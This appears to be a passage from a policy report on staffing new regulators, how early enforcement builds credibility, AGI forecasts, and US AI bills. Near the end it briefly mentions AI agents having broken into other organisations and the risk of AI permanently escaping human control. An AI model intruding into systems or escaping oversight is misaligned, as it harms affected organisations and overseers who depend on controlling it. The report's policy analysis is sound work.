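These freedoms help explain how AISI hired so quickly, but the jobs in the advert lasted only 12 to 24 months, and difficult tests and long legal cases need people who stay. High allowances can also cause resentment among civil servants doing similar work for half the money, and foreign staff may be harder to clear for access to secret information.

American officials have promoted short jobs too. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, defended two-year government assignments before members of Congress by saying that young people think about their careers in "small increments", according to FEDmanager's *Federal Hiring Push, Contractor Cuts, Faster Retirements*. Some Democrats worried about how such assignments would affect the stability of federal careers. A two-year assignment may suit a young engineer, but it can end before an enforcement dispute does. The CFPB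 took almost four years to find out whether Seila Law had to hand over its documents.

The AI Office avoids the slow competitions by recruiting from a database of applicants. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals to apply by 8 September 2026 for about 40 enforcement jobs during 2027. These are probably the 38 extra posts the Commission had proposed. When a post opens, the office invites the best matches in the database to tests and an interview. Contracts last one year at first and six at most.

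Collecting applications before the budget is approved saves time, because the office can begin choosing people as soon as it has the money. But applicants may wait many months with no promise of a job, and the Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment, which gives good candidates another reason to go elsewhere. The call also keeps the citizenship rule and requires applicants to know two EU languages.

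### Borrowing people instead of hiring them

Governments can lend each other staff. In May 2024, the European Commission asked member states for 20 national experts to join the new AI Office (Charalambous, 2024). It wanted six technologists, seven lawyers and seven policy specialists for one year, with possible extensions of up to four years.

Secondment avoids the EU's competitions and most of the risk of hiring the wrong person permanently. But the lending ministry loses an expert during the secondment. Seconded officials also expect to return home, so they may hesitate to press for a penalty their government dislikes. Only six of the 20 posts were technical, perhaps because few ministries had AI engineers to lend.

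Contractors can start sooner than new employees and bring skills the agency needs only occasionally, but the agency still needs enough of its own staff to supervise them, as the TSA learned from its hiring contract.

An expert panel brings in people who would never take a government job. The European Commission appointed 60 scientists to the AI Office's panel for two years. The terms of the call (European Commission, 2025) avoided one obstacle by allowing people from outside the EU to join, but formalised another by setting a target for national balance. The Commission aimed to include one to three nationals of each member state and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, as long as suitable candidates applied. With 30 countries, the minimum could take up half the seats, and France and Germany could have no more than three each.

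The panel also took time to set up. The call went out in June 2025, the Commission appointed the members a year later, and they first met shortly before enforcement began. Panel members also have other jobs, so they can't replace the staff who run day-to-day investigations.

### Hiring from the companies being regulated

The people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that Jade Leung, who came to AISI from OpenAI, also became the British prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and began splitting the week between the two jobs. One of the AI Office's early recruits came from Google.

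Critics of hiring from AI developers worry that former employees will go easy on old colleagues, or on companies they hope to work for next. These recruits may also still own shares in a developer. Even an honest official may share the industry's assumptions about which risks matter. These concerns are less serious for AISI than for the AI Office, which can penalise developers.

A regulator that refused to hire these people would depend more on what developers chose to tell it, and might not notice a misleading answer. Regulators therefore have to work out which safeguards reduce the risk of hiring them while keeping their expertise.

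The Commission chose Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI, an advisory role outside the AI Office. Snabe sat on the boards of several companies, including C3.ai and Google Cloud. The Commission said he would suspend those roles until his term ended in March 2027 and would face limits when he left, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). Suspending a role is a weaker safeguard than giving it up, because Snabe can expect to go back. That may be acceptable for someone who promotes the use of AI, but it would be hard to defend for someone deciding whether to fine Google.

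The AI Office's new contract staff will also be subject to conflict-of-interest rules, and members of the scientific panel must show that they are independent. A regulator can go further by barring staff from cases about their former employers. That works well in banking, where an examiner barred from one bank can inspect hundreds of others. It is harder with only a few frontier developers, because someone barred from Google's cases can't use their knowledge of Google where it would help most.

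Short contracts make the problem worse. Staff who must leave after two years, or after six at most, have to think about their next job, and the best-paid jobs in their field are at the companies they supervise. Longer contracts would reduce that pressure, and so would a waiting period before staff could join a developer they had investigated. But a waiting period would put off recruits who have already accepted a large pay cut. An agency that wants independent enforcement staff probably has to pay them more or offer them a permanent career.

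### Can AI do some of the work?

A regulator would need fewer specialists if AI tools could do much of its technical work, but official statements from 2025 and 2026 don't yet show that this has happened. Most of them concern ordinary administration, and they describe plans more often than results.

OPM has told agencies that they may use AI at every stage of hiring. Starr complained that personnel officers had been too cautious because they would be blamed for misuse while others benefited from the faster service. AI that picks out the relevant lines of a CV could shorten the assessment, but it won't shorten a recruit's notice period or widen the pool of eligible people. Kupor said in May 2026 that AI would not completely replace federal workers (Basch, 2026, *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year*).

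A group of outside advisers on the European Commission's civil service reported in October 2026 that efficiency gains from AI would depend on changes in administration. They recommended trials in two or three departments by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). In its 2026 call, the AI Office is still seeking people who can build and run tests, investigate companies and secure AI systems, so its managers evidently do not expect software to take over that work by 2027.

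## How soon must a new regulator act to be believed?

Staff and legal powers let a regulator enforce the law, but firms also have to believe it will. Three European regulators have taken charge of major digital laws since 2018: Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the European Commission and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom. After the new duties took effect, Ofcom took 7 months to issue its first fine, the European Commission 27 and the Irish regulator 31. But Ofcom had collected less than 2 percent of its fines by October 2026, and the Irish regulator damaged its reputation by opening investigations quickly and taking years to finish them. Their records suggest that firms and critics judge a new regulator more by whether it finishes cases and can enforce its decisions than by how soon it starts.

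### Why a firm might take a regulator seriously

The simplest account of credibility is deterrence. A firm compares the cost of obeying the law with the penalty it expects for breaking it:

*expected penalty = chance of being penalised × size of penalty*

Suppose a website would have to spend £200,000 on age checks, and the regulator can fine it £18 million for not having them. If the regulator fines one offender in 500, the expected penalty is £36,000, and a site that cares only about money will ignore the law. If the regulator instead fines one offender in four £1 million, the expected penalty is £250,000, and the same site will install the checks. Legislators set the maximum fine, but the chance of being fined depends on the regulator's staff, evidence and willingness to act.

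Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave a different account in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, which pictured enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion, which is cheap, and moves up to warnings, fines and closure only if a firm keeps resisting. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that firms cooperate at the persuasion stage because they can see that the regulator is able to escalate. On this view, a regulator can impose few penalties and still be credible. The approach fits what many inspectors already do. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, point to extensive studies of how inspectors negotiate compliance on site.

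The enforcement pyramid is harder for a new regulator to use, because no firm has yet seen it escalate from persuasion to penalties. Some regulators have therefore reversed the order. *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes how regulators enforcing new energy efficiency requirements began strictly, then became more flexible once they understood firms' behaviour and plans.

*Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, treats an agency's reputation as a set of beliefs held by several audiences, including companies, courts, politicians and scientists. They judge its results, ethics, respect for procedure and technical skill. *Regulating by Repute*, a review of the book, lists reasons to expect regulation to fail, such as corruption, incompetence and legal complexity. Carpenter uses reputation to explain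 why it so often works anyway. An agency can please one audience and lose another. For example, a quick fine that impresses the public may look careless to a judge.

### Three new laws and their first fines

All three regulators existed in some form before they got their new powers, so they had a head start over an agency built from scratch.

| | Ireland: data protection | European Commission: Digital Services Act | Ofcom: Online Safety Act |
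|---|---|---|---|
| Law passed | April 2016 | October 2022 | October 2023 |
| Main duties began | May 2018 | August 2023 | March 2025 |
| First formal investigation of a company | By October 2018 | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| First fine on a company | December 2020 | December 2025 | October 2025 |
| From duties to fine | 31 months | 27 months | 7 months |
| From law to fine | Over 4½ years | Just over 3 years | 2 years |

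The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. It opened its first proceedings on 18 December 2023, against X, formerly Twitter, less than four months after these duties began. Almost two years later, on 5 December 2025, it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue "verified" badges, keeping a poor public record of its advertisements and obstructing researchers. At that point it had not yet decided the harder part of the case, about illegal content and disinformation.

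The Commission imposed larger fines in 2026. It fined the shopping site Temu €200 million in the first half of the year, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. On 20 July it fined another shopping site, AliExpress, €550 million, its largest penalty under the Act until then, according to *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026). But the Commission had opened the AliExpress case in March 2024, so it took 28 months, longer than the case against X. Fines became more frequent mainly because cases opened in 2024 were ending.

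Christoph argues that the Commission's early proceedings had an effect well before any fine, because platforms that might have treated the Act as a formality saw that it was serious. Meta's case gives reason to doubt this. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, but the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four annual risk assessments. These findings are provisional and Meta can still contest them, but if they are right, more than two years of formal proceedings did not persuade Meta to fix a problem it had itself identified.

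### Ireland opened cases it could not finish

Under the EU's data protection law, the country where a company has its European headquarters leads cross-border cases involving that company. For Google, Meta, Apple, Twitter and many others, that country is Ireland. At the end of 2018, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had about 110 staff to oversee most of Silicon Valley as well as the country's own schools, shops and hospitals.

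Ireland's Data Protection Commission began quickly, opening 15 inquiries into multinational technology companies by the end of 2018, seven months after the GDPR took effect. It issued its first GDPR fine in May 2020, €75,000 against Ireland's child and family agency, and first fined a technology company that December, when it ordered Twitter to pay €450,000. Its first large fine, €225 million against WhatsApp, came in September 2021, more than three years after the law took effect. The commission had proposed €30 million to €50 million, but the board that brings together the EU's data protection authorities made it reconsider and raise the amount.

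In May 2021 the European Parliament asked the Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the law properly. That September the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98 percent of major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The regulator disputed this kind of count. Some of the delay was also outside its control, because it had to send its draft decisions to the other countries' authorities and deal with their objections.

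Ireland's regulator later imposed some of the largest privacy fines in the world, including €1.2 billion on Meta in May 2023. Its staff reached 251 at the start of 2025, and its annual report listed €652 million in fines, according to Kroet's *Irish privacy watchdog seeks extra funding to handle expanded role*. But the WhatsApp case was still unresolved more than four years after the fine. In February 2026, the EU's highest court ruled that the company could challenge the board's decision and sent the case back to a lower court.

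### Ofcom fined quickly and was rarely paid

The Online Safety Act requires websites and apps to protect British users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom opened a programme to enforce age checks on pornography sites on 16 January 2025, before the main duties on illegal content took effect in March (Ofcom, *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content*, 2025). A few duties had already begun in January, and the first fine came nine months later (Katten, *Lessons Learnt from Ofcom's First Enforcement of the Online Safety Act*). By 13 October, Ofcom had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps (Ofcom, 2025).

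The first fine, announced that day, was £20,000 for 4chan, an anonymous message board based in the United States. 4chan had ignored a formal request from Ofcom in April for its assessment of the risks of illegal content, and a second request about its revenue. Ofcom added £100 a day for up to 60 days. BetaNews' *UK regulators hit 4chan with paltry fine for failure to comply* compared the amount with the £18 million maximum that Ofcom had advertised when it opened the case. The legal maximum is higher for large companies, at 10 percent of worldwide revenue.

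Ofcom's later fines were bigger. It fined AVS Group, a pornography company, £1 million and Kick Online Entertainment £800,000 for failings in their age checks. Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA*, written after the first five fines, observed that none had yet been imposed on a well-known company.

In October 2026 Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total, and that two providers had paid £135,000 between them (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Most of the early targets were small services based abroad, with no assets in Britain that bailiffs could seize. Some had deliberately set up in places where it is hard to find out who owns a company.

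The deterrence formula must therefore also include the chance that the regulator collects the fine. In the earlier example, a £1 million fine imposed on one offender in four had an expected cost of £250,000. If the regulator collects only 2 percent of what it imposes, the expected cost falls to £5,000. Ofcom's collection rate should rise as it pursues unpaid fines, and larger companies have British assets it can seize.

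Ofcom can also ask a court to cut off a site's British income or block the site, but only while the site is still breaking the law. Griffiths explained that an unpaid fine alone is not enough. A foreign site can therefore ignore the Act until Ofcom reaches it, then start complying and leave the fine unpaid. Griffiths suggested that Parliament might close this gap.

The Act has still changed how some companies behave, roughly as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect. Two file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, began using software to detect known images of child sexual abuse after Ofcom raised concerns, and Ofcom closed their cases without fining them. Four others blocked British users instead. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) announced fines totalling £730,000 for a pornography provider that had also brought in age checks. In October Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and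 Grok investigation* reported that X was reviewing complaints about suspected hate and terror content faster, although Ofcom still doubted how well it removed such material.

Critics wanted action against bigger companies. Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, welcomed the work on pornography sites but told peers that Ofcom "just has not used its teeth", according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). The committee had opened its inquiry in July, citing evidence that the Act was "not working as well as it should" (Figueiredo, *UK online safety regime and regulator face new parliamentary scrutiny*, 2026). Lewis Silkin's *House of Lords committee seeks views on Online Safety Act* (2026) made the case for patience, since Ofcom had to build a new system of supervision while the technology and the harms were changing.

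Ofcom opened an investigation into Meta on 6 October 2026, the date of Griffiths's letter and almost 19 months after the main duties came into force (Ofcom, *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026). By the same measure, the European Commission opened its first case against a large platform within four months but took 27 months to fine anyone. Ofcom issued its first fine quickly partly because it chose a small target and a simple offence.

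### Do the first months set expectations for years?

Before the EU AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, researchers and campaign groups published an open letter urging the Commission to use them firmly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Touzet wanted the letter's message on record before the first decisions, and wanted the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

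Suppose a firm thinks a new regulator is equally likely to be active, penalising 20 percent of offenders each year, or passive, penalising 2 percent. The firm would then estimate its chance of a penalty at 11 percent if it broke the rules. With a £1 million fine, the expected penalty is £110,000, so the firm will spend £100,000 on compliance.

Suppose the firm knows of ten offenders, and a year passes without the regulator penalising any of them. That would happen about 11 percent of the time with an active regulator and 82 percent with a passive one. The firm should therefore lower its estimate of the probability that the regulator is active from 50 percent to about 12 percent. The expected penalty falls to about £41,000, and the firm stops complying. If the regulator had penalised at least one of the ten, the expected penalty would have risen to about £169,000.

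The drop is so large because the firm had almost no other evidence about the regulator. An old regulator with a long record could have a quiet year without anyone changing their mind about it. But silence is informative only if an active regulator would have acted by then. If everyone knows that a serious investigation takes two years, a firm learns very little from six months without a fine, but a lot from six months without a single formal question. Touzet's window is therefore too short for judging fines but about right for requests and proceedings. The AI Office sent its first binding requests about three weeks after getting the power to do so.

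Ireland is the best-documented case of a slow start doing lasting harm. When EU governments negotiated the DSA in 2021, they put the Commission in charge of the largest platforms, largely to avoid another bottleneck in Ireland. The AI Act also puts the Commission in charge of general-purpose models, an approach Christoph contrasts with the fragmented and slow enforcement of the data protection law. By the time Ireland imposed its largest fines, it had lost the chance to lead enforcement of the next big digital laws.

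Ireland's record supports a narrower claim than Touzet's. It opened 15 inquiries in the first seven months, as advocates of early action recommend, but its reputation suffered over the next three years because so few of them ended. Slowness was not the only complaint. The other authorities thought the WhatsApp fine was too low, so a quick fine of €30 million might have drawn just as much criticism.

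### What a lost case can cost

Others worry more about a regulator that acts before its case is ready. If it loses in court, the ruling can show that its powers are weaker than firms had thought, and every firm it later pursues can cite that ruling.

In 1989 the EPA used a 1976 law on toxic chemicals to ban most products containing asbestos. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but ruled that the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk, as the law required. The ruling made bans so hard to justify that, before Congress rewrote the law in 2016, the agency did not use it to ban any other chemical already on the market.

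The asbestos ban is an imperfect comparison with a first penalty, because it was a rule for a whole industry and the EPA was no longer new. But it was the first big test of that power. The EPA had spent ten years preparing the ban, so the case is weak evidence for simply waiting. More time helps if an agency uses it to gather the evidence a court will require, and the EPA had misjudged what evidence it needed.

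The European Commission has suffered a much less damaging defeat than the asbestos ruling, which raised the standard of proof for everything the EPA might try next. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the Commission's decisions charging Meta and TikTok fees for their supervision under the DSA, because the Commission had set out the calculation in the wrong type of legal document. This procedural mistake was embarrassing but fixable, and the court left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct it.

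The Commission has done better when companies have disputed whether the DSA's strictest rules apply to them. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records that Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat all lost such challenges in the EU's General Court, although Amazon and Zalando have appealed. Amazon won a temporary order that let it delay publishing information about its advertisers, but a higher court overturned it. If the Commission had lost these cases, which did not involve fines, it could have lost the basis for fining those companies later.

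A regulator can reduce the conflict between speed and care by starting with easy cases. Ofcom had to prove only that 4chan had received a legal request and not answered it, not that the site was dangerous. The Commission fined X on the narrower charges and left the arguments about illegal content for later. The CFPB settled with Capital One, so no judge could overturn its first penalty. But firms learn little from an easy first case about how the regulator will handle a hard one.

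### Technical competence and how to judge it

A firm can be sure that a regulator will act and still doubt that it can tell good conduct from bad. This weakens deterrence in a way that the simple formula misses, because a firm gains from obeying the law only if obeying makes a penalty less likely:

*gain from complying = (chance of a penalty for an offender − chance for a compliant firm) × size of penalty*

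If the fine is £10 million and a careless regulator fines 30 percent of offenders and, by mistake, 20 percent of compliant firms, complying lowers a firm's expected penalty by £1 million, from £3 million to £2 million. If a competent regulator fines only 15 percent of offenders but no compliant firms, complying lowers the expected penalty by £1.5 million, from £1.5 million to zero. The competent regulator therefore deters more, even though an offender is half as likely to be fined.

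An agency can also gain authority through competence, without penalising anyone. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate and withheld approval for more than a year, despite repeated pressure from the company. Doctors then discovered that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. In 1962 Congress greatly strengthened the FDA's powers, and the episode is central to Carpenter's account of the agency's reputation. The NRC, by contrast, lost authority when Three Mile Island exposed how little it had studied some of the most likely causes of an accident.

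Outsiders rarely get a test as clear as thalidomide. They can learn more from a regulator's published reasoning than from the number of fines. For instance, Ofcom's decisions on its first four fines show that it fined 4chan and Im.ge, an image-hosting site, £20,000 each, although 4chan had hundreds of thousands of monthly British users and Im.ge had 855. Ofcom explained that child protection groups had found abuse images on Im.ge. Readers can disagree with that judgement, but they can see how Ofcom reached it and that it had to estimate the user numbers from other people's data.

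Another sign is whether the regulator notices flaws in a company's own account. The European Commission objected that Temu's risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping and did not examine whether Temu's recommendations promoted illegal products. It criticised Meta for overlooking outside evidence about how many children under 13 used Facebook and Instagram. Specialists can check such objections against independent research, and the DSA helps by requiring large platforms to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Court rulings also help, but they arrive late, and judges often focus more on whether a regulator followed the law than on whether its science was right.

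Competence is much harder to judge when the work is private. The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" for checking whether they comply. Such discussions may fix a problem sooner than a formal case, but outsiders cannot see whether the office asked good questions or accepted weak answers. De Souza had the same problem in Britain when she asked Ofcom for the risk assessments that platforms had written under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom refused, and said it would try to stop her from using her legal powers as commissioner to obtain them.

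## Are regulators built too slowly to matter for advanced AI?

Most measures in the strongest AI bill now proposed would take effect in September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks a basic form of human-level AI will probably exist before 2028. Some people who fear advanced AI have concluded that it is too late for laws and regulators to help. These dates count against founding a new agency, but much less against strengthening existing bodies.

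### The sceptical argument

*Transformative AI* usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The argument against relying on regulators to control it has four premises:

1. A capable regulator takes years to build.
2. Transformative AI may arrive sooner than that.
3. A regulator that isn't ready by then will do little good.
4. Technical safety research, which looks for ways to make AI systems reliable and controllable, can help in the time that is left.

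The conclusion is that people and money should go to technical research instead of to building regulators.

Critics of this view have described people who hold something like it. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote that some people in AI safety had given up hope of a policy solution, which they called defeatist and premature. They also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper on people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had "basically given up on legislation or bilateral treaties" because they thought neither could happen fast enough. Piper replied that the only option left would be to persuade AI companies to slow down on their own, and called that "a terrible plan".

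Others accept part of the argument but draw a different conclusion. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, said that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with", according to a statement on Capitol Releases. He wants the government to rely on independent organisations that check AI systems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, worries more about bad rules than late ones. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Wrong regulation is worse than no regulation." But according to the same article, he had just warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised their safety standards.

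### When might transformative AI arrive?

Most forecasts are about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which Hassabis defines as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean something less demanding, roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. Legg's forecast comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

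| Who | Date of forecast | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a one-third chance within a year |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50 percent before 2028, provisionally 65 percent |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Within two to three years |
| 2,778 AI researchers, surveyed by the research group AI Impacts | Late 2023 | AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people | 50 percent by 2047 |

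The survey is the oldest forecast in the table, and its answers depended heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked the researchers what year AI would be able to fully automate every occupation, their combined answer was 2116.

Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Professional forecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI researchers somewhat slower, and the heads of AI companies slightly faster. In another survey, in December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important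 open problems.

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months took between six and 18 months. If the same ratio applied to Hassabis's forecast, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. That is a large extrapolation, because Todd mostly scored forecasts of test results and company revenue over a short period. Todd also found that forecasters had correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far, so AI can pass tests long before it transforms society.

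The date also depends on what counts as AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither defined the term. The dates when particular dangers appear matter more for a regulator. AI agents had already broken into other organisations by July 2026, so a new agency would be too late for some harms but could still be early for others.

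### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
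| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff working inside AI companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve. That could stop a company from fully automating its AI research, which many people fear would speed up progress beyond human control. The draft also includes civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most other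 measures would start 18 months later.

Congress has been quicker to write AI bills than to vote on them. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that two House members published a long draft in June 2026 and introduced its core seven weeks later, on 23 July, as the original FRONTIER Act. But by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that haven't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

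### A calendar for an agency that doesn't exist yet

Suppose Congress passes the SAFE AI Act and the regulator has to build most of its workforce afterwards. It can use its main powers once they are in force and it has enough staff and tests to apply them. It can hire people during the 18-month delay, so only the slower of the two matters:

*first use of main powers = passage date + the longer of 18 months and the hiring time*

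The calendar uses three assumed passage dates. In the first, Congress acts within ten weeks of meeting in January 2027, as quickly as it created the TSA after the September 11 attacks. The second allows for a year of ordinary bargaining. In the third, the bill has to wait until the next president takes office in January 2029.

The hiring times of twelve and thirty months are also assumptions. The CFPB took about twelve months to open with almost 500 employees, and the EU AI Office took a little under thirty months after opening to find its lead scientific adviser.

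| Congress passes the bill | Hiring takes 12 months | Hiring takes 18 months | Hiring takes 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | September 2028 | September 2028 | September 2029 |
| January 2028 | July 2029 | July 2029 | July 2030 |
| March 2029 | September 2030 | September 2030 | September 2031 |

A first penalty would come later still. The CFPB issued its first penalty 12 months after opening, and the same interval here would put the earliest penalty in September 2029.

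The date the law passes affects the result most. Going from the earliest date to the latest adds 24 months, while going from the fastest hiring to the slowest adds 12. This ranking doesn't depend much on the ranges chosen, because every month that Congress waits delays the regulator by a month, whereas hiring causes no delay unless it takes more than 18 months.

Shortening the legal delay would help less than it seems, because a regulator would still need time to hire. If Congress cut the delay from 18 months to six, a regulator that needed 12 months to hire would be ready six months sooner, in March 2028 at the earliest, while one that needed 18 months would be ready no sooner.

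Every date in the table falls after the end of 2027, by which time Legg thinks minimal AGI will probably exist. Only the earliest date falls before Hassabis's window of about October 2028 to October 2029, though all of them fall long before 2047. Even Legg's provisional estimate leaves about a one-in-three chance that minimal AGI will arrive after 2027, so a new regulator might still be ready in time.

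A late regulator could also be useful. The EPA opened long after factories had begun polluting rivers, and it still made them stop. The sceptic's third premise therefore holds only if the worst harm from AI would come soon after AI became capable of causing it, and nobody could undo it. That might be true of an AI permanently escaping human control, but it is much less likely to be true of fraud, hacking or unsafe products, which a regulator could keep reducing for decades.

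### Could an existing body take the powers?

An existing body can skip much of the hiring. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would give the Energy Department 90 days to start testing the most powerful AI systems. Developers who refused to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains that the department would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system, which could include a new agency. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, testing would be due to start in June, 15 months before the main measures of the SAFE AI Act.

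A legal deadline doesn't guarantee that an agency can meet it. The EPA met its deadline for air quality standards but missed the one for industrial discharge limits. The Energy Department's laboratories know a lot about nuclear weapons and have some of the world's largest computers, but they have less experience judging whether an AI system might escape control.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), has more of the right experience but very little money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that a proposed requirement for developers to pass tests before releasing a model would be only as effective as the centre's capacity allowed. Without enough staff and tools to assess every new model, the centre would either delay releases or approve models without adequate testing. The House draft of June 2026 would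 have written the centre into law and let the Commerce Secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That would make the centre harder for a later administration to close, but it wouldn't by itself pay for more testers.

States are another option. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for frontier developers. In November 2026 a report for California's governor recommended letting the state issue emergency shutdown orders and limit the automation of AI research. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on this with the legislature in January. Hashim and colleagues consider the states the best hope for fast action. But a state would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists, and Congress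 could override its law. The House draft of June 2026 would have overridden many state AI laws, although none of the three later bills would override stronger state laws.

### Recruiting before the law applies

The CFPB and the EU AI Office both prepared before their powers took effect, which helped them start quickly once they did.

In the calendar, starting to hire six months before the bill passed would save up to six months, but only if hiring would take longer than the 18-month legal delay. A regulator that needed 12 months to hire would not be able to enforce any sooner, but it could use the extra time to build tests, which can take months.

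An agency that doesn't exist yet has no budget, and federal agencies generally can't spend money that Congress hasn't approved. Officials could write job descriptions and collect applications, but they couldn't promise anyone a job. An existing body can recruit early much more easily, because it can hire people for its current work and give them new duties when the law changes.

### Can outside evaluators do the work?

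Both the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent organisations to test models. These organisations can pay more than the government and avoid its hiring rules. The White House has also turned to them. According to Hashim and colleagues, its Super Intelligence Force, a group led by the director of national intelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the White House unveiled the group less than three months before that deadline.

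A developer can sign a contract with an auditor in a few weeks, but that doesn't guarantee a good audit. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the proposal it examined relied on a private assessment industry that would have to be built from scratch. It thought that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, government testers might be faster and more independent. Auditors also have a reason to please a developer that chooses and pays them.

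Outside evaluators still need a regulator to act on what they find. Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, supports placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only a law can require every company to accept them. The government would also have to check the monitors' work, and the TSA had too few officials to check the work of the contractors that handled its hiring. Outside evaluators can therefore reduce the number of specialists a regulator needs to employ, but it still has to employ some.

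### Building now for use in a crisis

A government may act much faster than usual after a disaster, and a body that already has staff and tests could then use new powers at once. The NRC changed many of its rules within 17 months of the accident at Three Mile Island, and a new agency would have spent much of that time hiring.

AI has already shocked governments several times. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the Trump administration dismissed AI's security risks for months, but began to take them more seriously after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. In early June, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

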